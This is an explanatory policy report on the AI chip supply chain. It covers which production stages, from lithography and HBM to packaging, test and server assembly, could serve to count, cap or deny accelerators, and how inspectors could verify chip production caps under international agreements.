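# Counting, capping and denying AI chips: what each stage of the supply chain can enforce

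## How is an AI accelerator made, and who controls each step?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers of the largest models run many thousands of accelerators together in data centers, so a government that can influence the supply of chips gains some influence over AI. The United States already restricts sales of the fastest chips to China, and researchers have proposed international agreements under which countries would count the accelerators that factories make, or limit the total. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are an appealing target because they are physical objects from a supply chain with very few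 firms at its key steps, whereas people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models.

Rules that count, cap or deny AI chips need an enforcement point, which is a company, facility or border where someone can apply the rule to everything that passes through. Following a single accelerator through the supply chain shows where those points might be. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU is a useful example because *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecast that it would ship in larger numbers during 2026 than its successor, Rubin.

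### Design

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its engineers start from targets for speed, memory and power and produce a complete layout of roughly a hundred billion transistors per chip. Their design software comes mainly from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and from Siemens. Specialist workshops turn the resulting data files into masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip.

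The American firms Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon dominate chip design. The main Chinese designers are Huawei and Cambricon. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, Google designs the overall architecture of its AI chip, the TPU, while Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design, places the manufacturing orders and sells the finished chips to Google. The factory's customer can therefore differ from the chip's eventual owner, which complicates any rule that depends on knowing the buyer.

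### Lithography and other manufacturing equipment

A chip consists of many patterned layers, and factories print the patterns with light. A machine called a scanner uses the mask to project a pattern onto a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch away or add material according to the pattern. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times. Shorter wavelengths print finer details. Older scanners use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers (billionths of a meter), and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometers. To make EUV light, the scanner fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the scanner directs it through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses.

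ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV scanners, and it gets their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the leading makers of the tools that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers. A fab (a chip factory) needs all of these tools.

Accelerators do not depend on ASML's latest scanner model, High-NA. According to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, a Taiwanese report on an October 2026 investor call, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the chipmaker would adopt High-NA only once the technology is mature and worth its cost. A single scanner can print layers of a phone processor, an accelerator or a memory chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for EUV machines at SK Hynix, a memory maker, to get more memory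 from it.

### Logic wafers

A wafer is a silicon disc 30 centimeters across. Blank wafers, chemicals and masks go into the fab, and wafers covered in finished circuits come out. Each rectangle of circuitry on the wafer is a die, which a saw later cuts free. A logic die computes rather than stores data.

A Blackwell die measures roughly 800 square millimeters, close to the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure, so a wafer holds only about 60. Some dies will have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. If 45 of the 60 passed, the yield would be 75 percent, and because each Blackwell GPU contains two dies, the wafer would supply 22 GPUs with one die left over. Designers reduce the loss by including spare computing units, so that a die with a few faulty ones can still be sold.

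TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes the dies for Blackwell. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC's only competitors in advanced chips are Samsung and Intel, both behind it in technology. In 2026 all the main accelerator families were moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, a generation name that no longer measures any part of the chip. Huawei is an exception to Wei's claim in October, reported by NOWnews, that every AI customer works with TSMC. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it relies on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which uses older scanners.

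Most of this capacity is in Taiwan. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometer production in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028, so at the end of 2026 all its 3-nanometer wafers still come from Taiwan. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a new generation, build the capacity and reach high volume. Existing lines are more flexible, and TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer work.

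Accelerators share these lines with phones and PCs. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek buy 3-nanometer wafers for phone processors, and Intel buys them for PC chips. When wafers are short, TSMC decides who gets them, and Chiam and colleagues found that it gave AI customers clear priority in 2026. Chen (2026) reported in September, in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, that Nvidia and Apple still took the largest part of TSMC's advanced capacity.

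### High-bandwidth memory

A processor can compute only as fast as memory supplies it with data, and ordinary memory chips are too slow for an accelerator. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its manufacturer turns wafers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, into stacks by thinning the dies, piling eight or more on top of each other and connecting them with vertical wires through the silicon. A Blackwell GPU uses eight stacks, which hold 288 gigabytes in the later B300 version. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading accelerators by the end of 2025.

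Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron, an American firm with large DRAM fabs in Taiwan and Japan. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) estimates their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50 percent for SK Hynix, 33 for Samsung and 18 for Micron. The shares total 101 because of rounding and leave no visible room for a fourth supplier. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had 9 percent of the whole DRAM market in the third quarter. The market tracker behind that figure expected CXMT's share to fall once the Korean firms began shipping the newest generation of HBM.

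Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, but the fabs that make its DRAM wafers also supply memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and memory makers can move wafers from one use to the other as prices change. In early 2026 ordinary memory had become so expensive that, in the view of Chiam and colleagues, customers would have to pay more than their contract prices to get additional HBM.

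### Advanced packaging and final test

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM into one unit. TSMC calls its process CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. It sets the dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, and mounts the interposer on a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. Two dies and eight stacks become one GPU. Before this step, they are separate parts from different factories, often in different countries.

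Packaging mistakes are expensive because every part has already passed its own tests. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that fewer than twenty packages in a thousand fail.

TSMC also dominates packaging, though less completely than it dominates logic. It has passed some CoWoS work to specialist packaging firms, chiefly ASE and its subsidiary SPIL in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) describes these partners as adding capacity. Intel sells a rival process, EMIB, which Google and Amazon have begun to use for some of their accelerators. Intel's chief executive said in July that the company was preparing to scale up a newer version for products due in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. GlobalFoundries, an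 American foundry, has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States, but only from 2028.

Each finished package then goes to final test, where machines run it through its functions and engineers reject the failures and grade the rest by speed. Much of this work takes place in Taiwan, at firms such as King Yuan Electronics and ASE, on testers from Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States. Testing has also become a bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites reports that a Blackwell GPU takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, the previous generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

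### Servers, sale and installation

A packaged GPU cannot work alone, so assemblers mount it on a circuit board and add ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. Most Blackwell chips go into Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own general-purpose processors. Taiwanese contract manufacturers, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, do most of the assembly at plants in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names, and some large cloud companies assemble their own. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia itself brought in only about a fifth of its data center revenue, so Nvidia sold most of its GPUs before they were built into servers.

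Ownership then passes along different routes. A GPU may go from Nvidia to a server maker, then perhaps to a reseller, and then to a cloud company or laboratory. A TPU usually goes from Broadcom to Google, which installs it in its data centers and rents out time on it to customers such as Anthropic. The largest buyers of accelerators are American cloud companies, which have data centers in many countries. Installation requires a building with enough electricity and cooling. Wei said in October that TSMC had sent teams to the United States to check cloud providers' progress on data centers and power supply.

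### How long each step takes and what else it serves

The times below are rough, and most are industry rules of thumb rather than figures that the companies publish.

| Step | Rough time | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Two to four years for a new generation | Each design is specific to one chip |
| Manufacturing equipment | Three to eight months from order to delivery for many tools, a year or more for an EUV scanner | Every kind of advanced chip |
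| Logic wafers | Three to four months per wafer | Phone and PC processors, networking chips |
| HBM | About six months, including the DRAM wafers | Almost none, but the DRAM wafers also serve phones, PCs and servers |
| Advanced packaging | Several weeks | Some server processors and other data center chips |
| Final test | Days to weeks | Most kinds of chip, on similar machines |
| Server assembly | Days to weeks per rack | Ordinary servers |
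| Sale and installation | Weeks to months, if the building is ready | Ordinary cloud computing |

Logic and HBM production run in parallel, so an accelerator takes roughly half a year to go from the first logic wafer to a finished server, as long as the memory is ready in time. Amazon's Trainium3 fits that estimate. Chiam and colleagues describe its wafers entering production from early 2026 and a large rise in output in the second half of the year.

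Some flagship phones also use the kind of packaging listed in the table, according to an analyst quoted in Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs*, though the article says most consumer devices do not.

### Measuring computing power

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a bare number of chips means little. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP, which BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers them, defines in a technical note to its control list:

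TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result is used.

Nvidia's H100, the main Hopper chip, performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. Its TPP is the same on 8-bit numbers, which it processes twice as fast. For a server, the exporter adds up the TPPs of the chips, so eight H100s come to 126,720.

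Researchers more often use the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. A Blackwell GPU in an NVL72 rack is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the 72-GPU rack counts as about 180 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million in January 2026. The unit does not measure memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of HBM against the H100's 80 and is better for many tasks.

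### What makes a step a candidate enforcement point

A step is worth considering as an enforcement point if it has few operators, an identifiable product and no ready substitute. With few operators, a government or inspector has only a handful of companies to deal with. EUV lithography has one supplier, while server assembly is spread across many firms in many countries.

A product is identifiable if an observer can recognize it as an accelerator or as part of one. A finished GPU package and an HBM stack both qualify, but an EUV scanner does not, because it could be used entirely to make phone processors. Sastry and colleagues had this property in mind when they discussed an international registry of AI chips. Fabs, assembly and test firms, and end users would track each chip, possibly by a unique physical identifier that the manufacturer adds during production.

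Buyers can't go around the rule while they have no ready substitute, but that can change within a few years. In late 2024, an accelerator designer who needed advanced packaging had little choice but to wait for TSMC. By the end of 2026, that designer could take some of the work to Intel, ASE or Amkor.

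## What is the difference between counting, capping and denying?

A government with authority over an enforcement point can count the accelerators that pass through it, cap the total, or deny them to particular buyers. Counting means estimating how many accelerators the makers produced, with a known error and in a way others can trust. Capping means holding total output at or below an agreed limit, whoever the buyers are. Denying means preventing a given buyer from getting any accelerators while others may still buy them.

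Policy papers often group these functions together. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and lists both production caps and export controls as "hardware restrictions". Six of the proposals include some tracking of chip production, three include export controls on AI chips, and two include production caps. The grouping suits the paper's purpose, which is to keep new chips inside monitored facilities, but caps and export controls affect supply differently. Limits on how companies use their chips, such as the audited shares of computing power described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), are a different kind of rule.

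### One maker and three buyers

Suppose one company makes 100 identical chips a year and sells 50 to buyer A, 30 to buyer B and 20 to buyer C. The table shows what each buyer might receive under different rules.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Count only | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Deny C; A and B take the rest | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Deny C; A and B want no more | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
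| Cap of 80; equal cuts for all | 40 | 24 | 16 | 80 |
| Cap of 80; C outbids the others | 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Cap of 80 and deny C | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80 |

An inspector who counts the chips learns that there were 100, and the buyers receive what they would have received anyway.

If the government forbids sales to C, the maker has 20 chips to sell elsewhere. When accelerators are scarce, as they were in 2026, A and B will probably buy them. C loses its supply, its competitors gain 20 chips, and the world gets as much new computing power as before. If A and B wanted no more chips, the maker would probably cut production to 80. The total would then be the same as under a cap of 80, but it would rise again as soon as A or B ordered more.

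A cap of 80 removes 20 chips from the market but doesn't determine which buyers get fewer. The maker could cut every order by a fifth, or it could sell to the highest bidder, in which case C might still get its full 20. Sastry and colleagues make the same point about a yearly limit on AI chip production, which they call a "compute quota" although it would apply to total output and not to one buyer's share. They argue that a quota alone would not help a government choose who gets chips, except that higher prices might drive some buyers out. A government that wants to reduce the total and also keep chips from C needs both a cap and a denial rule.

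The unit of the cap also matters. If the maker switched from H100s to Blackwell GPUs, which are about 2.5 times as fast, its 80 chips would supply as much computing power as 200 H100s, twice the output before the cap. A limit on computing power therefore has to use a unit such as the H100-equivalent, and inspectors have to identify the model of each chip as well as count the chips. Export officials have an easier task, since they only need to know whether a model is fast enough to require a license.

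### What each function requires

| | Counting | Capping | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Quantity | Quantity, including any output outside the count | Identity of the buyer and the final user |
| Power | Access to plants or records | Authority to stop production | Authority to refuse a sale |
| Consent | The host government's, for inspections | That of every government whose producers the cap covers | That of governments with authority over suppliers, but not the buyer's |
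| Error that defeats it | Miscounting or false records | Undetected output above the limit | Diversion to the forbidden buyer |

We can know how many chips exist without knowing who bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that put the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million and trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the rest, about 1.12 million are listed under China, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The unknown owners make little difference to an estimate of the total, but they are a serious problem for an official who has to keep chips from a particular buyer, because that buyer may be one of them. Conversely, a customs officer can stop a shipment to a particular buyer without knowing how many chips the maker produced that year.

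*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a register of production volumes, technical specifications and sales records for use in both production and export controls. A count or a cap would use the production volumes, and denial would depend on the sales records. The register could have accurate production volumes and still contain false sales records.

A government can estimate a rival's chip production for its own planning without the rival's consent, but it will usually need some access to the factories if it wants the rival to accept the figure. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods of checking compliance by the cooperation they require. Governments can study satellite images, customs data and financial transactions without asking the country they suspect. Inspectors inside a chip factory could determine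 how many chips it makes, but they need that country's permission to enter. Satellite images can be ambiguous, and other governments may suspect that an intelligence agency's documents are fake, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out.

A cap also requires someone with the authority to stop production at the limit. A government may have that authority over plants in its own territory, but no government has it over all the plants that matter. A worldwide cap would need several governments to agree, and some of them would be restricting their own most profitable companies. Sastry and colleagues expect a limit on output to raise prices, which would hurt buyers who already struggle to afford chips. They think it might also cut chipmakers' profits and turn powerful firms against the limit. A limit could discourage investment in new factories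 too, and since a factory takes years to build, output might not recover for several years after the limit ended.

One proposed alternative is a "compute reserve", in which a government or group of governments would buy most or all leading AI chips at market prices, then resell them or rent out time on them at a chosen pace. This would limit the release of chips instead of their production, so chipmakers would still have a reason to build factories. The reserve's operators could also turn away buyers they had not vetted, so the same institution could both cap and deny.

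The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations already give the United States the legal authority it needs to deny chip exports. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), that authority remained intact when the government withdrew the Diffusion rule, a 2025 regulation that had sorted countries into three tiers. Export law does not let officials limit how many chips a company makes for domestic customers, so a domestic cap would need a different legal basis.

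A denial needs the cooperation of the suppliers' governments, but not of C's. If C could buy the same chip from companies in two countries, both countries would have to refuse. Even then, the denial works only as well as officials can identify the final user. Suppose B buys 30 chips and secretly resells 10 to C. The maker's books would contain no sales to C, and a count of 100 would still be correct, yet C would have half its former supply. A could also rent C time on its chips without moving any of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists abilities that export controls assume officials have but do not provide, including checking end users after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping forbidden buyers from renting equivalent power or combining slower chips.

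### When is a cap verified?

A government could cap its own chipmakers and ask the world to believe it. Rivals are unlikely to accept that. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. A verified cap is one whose observance the other parties can confirm for themselves, and it has to satisfy this condition:

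counted output + counting uncertainty + the most that could be made uncounted ≤ limit

Counting uncertainty is the possible error in the output figure for plants that inspectors can see. Uncounted output is whatever might come from a secret plant, an undeclared line in a known plant, or a country that does not admit inspectors.

Suppose again that the limit is 80. Inspectors count 74 chips, with a possible error of 3 in either direction, and judge that at most 2 more could have come from elsewhere. The total is at most 79, so the cap is verified. Now suppose that they cannot rule out a hidden plant making 10 chips a year. The total could then be as high as 87. The maker may have kept to the limit, but the other parties have no way to know. To satisfy the condition, even an honest maker would have to cut its declared output to 67, which is 13 chips a year below the limit.

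Failing the condition does not prove cheating. With a counting error of 3, inspectors could prove a violation only if they counted at least 84 chips. Any count from 68 to 83 would leave the question open, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on what happens in that case.

A small percentage error in a chip count can still be a large number of chips. If the limit is one million chips, a 5 percent uncertainty is 50,000 chips. Sastry and colleagues say companies typically use tens of thousands of chips to train and run advanced models, so an error of that size could cover enough hardware for a leading AI system.

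In some cases inspectors could verify a cap without an exact count. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the number of lithography machines in a factory, or even its floor area, could set an upper bound on its output. If the machines could make at most 70 chips a year and no more than 5 could come from elsewhere, the total must be below a cap of 80. If the machines could make 200, the bound would be too loose to verify that cap.

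More inspectors at a declared plant would improve the count, but they would not find an undeclared plant. Nuclear inspections had the same problem. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the declarations with measurements, sealed containers and cameras. Baker recounts how the early system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and inspectors can now visit nearly any location in countries that accept the additional rules. Baker found no known major failure of the strongest version.

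Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, are a closer parallel to a cap because they limited the number of deployed missiles, bombers or warheads. Under some of them, each side only watched the other by satellite. Under others, the two countries also declared how many weapons they had at each site and allowed inspections. Baker explains that if a country reports only a national total, its rival needs to know about many sites to disprove it, whereas one visit can expose a false figure for a single site. For the same reason, chip declarations by plant would be easier to check than a single annual figure for each company.

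The comparison has limits. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and satellites can photograph missile silos, whereas a box of accelerators is small and inert. But making accelerators requires very large, complex factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think covert factories cannot make frontier AI chips today and probably won't be able to in the coming years. They expect covert production to become more feasible if less computing power is enough to do harm, since smaller or simpler plants would then matter.

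Their argument concerns secrecy, but a cap can also fail because a country openly refuses to take part. If the limit covered the whole world and China admitted no inspectors, the parties would have to count the most that SMIC and other Chinese factories could plausibly make. A complete ban would not avoid the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that inspectors would still have to check that factories had closed or were making only other kinds of chips. With a limit of zero, the condition holds only if no uncounted production is possible.

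### Why denial does not need the sum

Denial does not require the buyers who can still get chips to hold back, so officials who refuse to sell to C do not have to show C that A and B are doing so. They aim to leave C with fewer chips than it would otherwise have, and each sale they stop contributes to that, whether the maker produces 100 chips or 100,000.

Denial can also survive errors that would ruin a verified cap. When B resells 10 chips to C, C still has only half of what it used to buy, and officials can consider that a partial success. Under a cap of 80, each party limits itself because it believes the others are doing so. If they discover 10 uncounted chips, they lose that reason, even if total output is still lower than it would have been without the agreement.

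Officials can refuse the next sale to C even if their estimate of its stock is bad, but they need estimates to judge whether denial is working. C might get chips from smugglers, rent them abroad or make its own. If C's own factories can supply 20 chips a year, even a perfectly enforced denial achieves little.

### What earlier frameworks leave out

Earlier research on economic networks also distinguishes observing from denying. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global business tends to concentrate in a few hubs, partly because large hubs are efficient and partly because a network is more useful when others already use it. A state with authority over a hub can gather information about everyone who depends on it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

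They compare two networks to show that a state can have the power to obtain information without the power to exclude users. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment instructions between banks, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its allies could make SWIFT hand over information and exclude users if they agreed among themselves. With the internet, the United States could make companies provide data without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they exclude other states. Controlling a hub was not enough, because each use of it also required suitable laws and agencies. Similarly, a government might have the right to see a chip factory's production records but not to block its sales, or the reverse.

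The panopticon and chokepoint effects correspond roughly to counting and denial, and neither limits total volume. A state that uses a chokepoint excludes some users while others keep their access. The panopticon effect gives one state an advantage over its rivals, who need not know what it has learned. Under a verified cap, by contrast, those rivals have to trust the count, and they may have to open their own factories to inspection in return.

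Sastry and colleagues come closer to the question of caps. They base their case for governing AI through chips on four properties:

- **Detectability.** Large-scale AI training requires data centers that are hard to hide because of their size and power use.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it.
- **Quantifiability.** People can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
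- **Supply chain concentration.** A few companies dominate several of the steps in production.

AI chips can be counted because they are quantifiable, and people can be denied access to them because they are excludable. A concentrated supply chain helps with counting, capping and denying. Detectability applies mainly to data centers, so it could help inspectors find chips that an earlier count missed.

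A verified cap also needs a reliable figure for production outside the count, which does not follow from these properties. Inspectors can measure chips only in the warehouses they have found. Sastry and colleagues think computing power is perhaps the easiest input to AI to limit verifiably, but their discussion of a yearly limit covers prices, profits and investment, not how accurate the count would have to be. In a separate discussion of a chip registry, they judge that it would be very difficult to build a factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the leading edge. To catch factories that report too little, they suggest installing instruments on manufacturing equipment and looking for undeclared purchases of materials. Such checks could reduce how much a maker could produce uncounted, but the parties to a cap would still have to agree on a figure for the remainder.

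## Which production stages can count accelerators as they are made?

Accelerators are easiest to count at a production stage that handles discrete units, such as memory stacks or packages, because two people can count the same tray and get the same number. Each unit should correspond to a fixed number of accelerators, so that an inspector can convert the count into finished chips. The stage should handle few other products, since the inspector has to pick out the accelerators from everything else on the line, and it should take place at few sites, because every site needs its own inspectors. Outsiders should also be able to check the maker's records against something the maker does not control, such as a supplier's invoices.

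The table applies these criteria to five stages. It assumes a wafer with 60 candidate dies, a yield of 60 to 80 percent and an accelerator with two dies, like Nvidia's Blackwell GPU.

| Stage | What an inspector counts | Accelerators per unit | Other products | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Wafers carrying accelerator dies | 18 to 24 | Most of the output | A few fabs, mostly in Taiwan |
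| HBM | Memory stacks | One-eighth for Blackwell, one-fifth for the H100 | Almost none | Plants of three companies |
| Advanced packaging | Finished packages | One, less a few percent that fail | Some server and networking chips | TSMC and a few partners or rivals |
| Final test | Packages that pass | One | Most kinds of chip, on similar machines | Specialist firms, many in Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Chips on boards or in racks | One per chip, 72 per NVL72 rack | Ordinary servers | Many plants in several countries |

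### Logic wafers and the yield problem

Fabs already keep detailed records of every wafer, so an inspector could count them without much trouble. Identifying the wafers that carry accelerators is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced logic capacity for accelerators in 2025, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than all four. The same estimates imply that TSMC shipped about 3.4 million wafers at 3 and 5 nanometers that year. If 1 percent of those wafers carried accelerators but were recorded as phone processors, the count would miss 34,000 wafers, or about 700,000 accelerators at a yield of 70 percent.

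Even a perfect wafer count leaves the yield unknown. Suppose inspectors count exactly 100,000 accelerator wafers and know only that between 60 and 80 percent of the dies work:

100,000 × 60 × 0.60 ÷ 2 = 1.8 million accelerators

100,000 × 60 × 0.80 ÷ 2 = 2.4 million accelerators

The difference is 600,000 accelerators. Epoch AI considers yields of 50 to 85 percent typical for the most advanced processes, which would widen the range of results to between 1.5 and 2.55 million.

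Suppose an agreement caps output at 2 million accelerators. To be sure of the cap, inspectors would have to assume the highest plausible yield, 80 percent, and allow only about 83,000 wafers. If the true yield were 60 percent, an honest maker would get only 1.5 million accelerators, a quarter less than its allowance. If inspectors instead believed a maker who claimed 60 percent, they would allow 111,000 wafers, and at a true yield of 80 percent the maker would get almost 2.7 million. The maker knows the yield and gains by understating it.

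Yield also depends on which models the maker chooses to sell, because a die with too many faulty units for the best model may be good enough for a slower one. Inspectors could watch the electrical tests on a sample of wafers, but the results change as a process matures, and chipmakers guard them closely.

### Memory stacks

A stack of HBM is a better unit to count than a wafer because its manufacturer has already tested it and almost every stack goes into an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers bought about 90 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025, up from 66 percent in 2024.

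The number of memory stacks per accelerator varies by model. An H100 uses five and a Blackwell GPU uses eight, so 40 million stacks could go into 8 million H100s or 5 million Blackwell GPUs. To convert a count of stacks into a count of accelerators, inspectors need to know the mix of models, which they would have to get from the chip designers or packaging plants.

Buyers can also store stacks for a long time before using them. Chinese companies stockpiled stacks in December 2024, just before US controls on HBM exports took effect. Epoch AI cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that Samsung sent these companies about 7 million stacks that month. Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator uses four, so an inspector counting stacks would have overcounted Chinese accelerators by up to 1.75 million. A stack count therefore gives an upper limit on the accelerators that designers could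 build with HBM, and it is useful mainly as a check on a count at a later production stage.

### Packages before and after the final test

Packaging is the earliest step at which an accelerator exists as one object. Inspectors would count packages rather than interposer wafers, the industry's usual unit for CoWoS capacity, because fewer accelerators fit on a wafer as they get larger. Accelerators also take up most of these lines. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025, and the rest includes other designers' chips and idle machines.

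Epoch AI estimates that the mature version of CoWoS yields 95 to 99 percent working packages, so if 2 million packages entered the line, between 1.9 and 1.98 million accelerators would come out. The uncertainty is 80,000 accelerators, compared with 600,000 in the wafer example. The version used for Blackwell began with lower yields, which improved after a design change in late 2024, and a future generation could also have lower yields at first.

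An inspector at final test can count working accelerators without estimating yield. If 2 million packages pass, the maker has 2 million working accelerators, however many dies it discarded in the fab. Testing also establishes each chip's model and speed grade, which inspectors need if they count in H100-equivalents.

The easiest way to cheat at this stage is to report working chips as failures. Suppose 2.04 million packages reach the testers and 98 percent pass. If the maker records a pass rate of 95 percent, it can hide about 61,000 working GPUs among the rejects. Inspectors could retest a sample of the rejects and watch the maker destroy the rest. They would also have to count serial numbers instead of test runs, because a plant may test the same chip several times.

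A maker could also keep accelerators out of the count by sending untested packages to another plant. Test machines work on many kinds of chip, so inspectors could not assume that a plant with the right testers was handling accelerators. The count would omit stored dies and stacks until someone packaged them, and it would exclude plants that never admitted inspectors, including Chinese ones if China stayed out.

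### Server assembly

Accelerators are large and easy to count by the time they reach a server plant, but assembly happens in many places, since even a small firm can mount them in ordinary servers. Accelerators can also sit in a warehouse as spares, or return to a plant for repair and go out again in a different machine.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so their revenue can't show when or where the chips reach a data center. Assembly records are still a useful check. If test plants reported 2 million good GPUs but only 1.9 million were in servers or known stocks, inspectors would need to look for the other 100,000.

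### How inspectors would monitor the factories

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes locating chips once, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then maintaining a chain of custody, which is a continuous record of where each chip is and who holds it. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. Cameras could do the same in a test plant or warehouse.

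They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because developers may learn to spread a training run over many small sites, which would be harder to find than one large site, whereas new chips come from a narrow supply chain. Whistleblower programs and interviews could add evidence about chip production that physical checks miss. For example, a technician may know about an unrecorded night shift even if no camera covers the line.

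Chips could eventually report their own locations. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that answers messages from servers in known places, so that the response times show roughly where it is. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method.

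They judge some verification methods to be closer to ready than others. Inspectors could start physically inspecting data centers immediately if governments let them in. Most of the other methods need years of research and development, and the authors say governments should start some tasks early, including tracking the chip supply chain. They consider verification of many AI agreements feasible, even at short notice, given strong political support and some participation by the countries under inspection.

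Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. They rate rules on data center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That rating concerns what chips compute, which is harder to check than how many chips exist. They also make the pessimistic assumptions that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing power needed. If so, even a small number of chips missed in a factory count could matter, and an error that seems acceptable now may be too large in a few years.

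In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the proposals by Scher and Thiergart and by Harack and colleagues both include fab inspections and the tracking of chip production. The 2025 proposal by Baker and colleagues includes production tracking and a registry of chip locations but no fab inspections, so it would depend more on records and on checks after the chips leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be enough, for now, to track every new chip from fabrication to installation and to halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. Their assessment covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the hardest part of producing a count that both would trust.

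None of these methods has to stand alone, because inspectors can compare stages with an inventory audit. For HBM the sum is:

opening stock + deliveries − stacks in GPUs that passed − stacks in failed packages = closing stock

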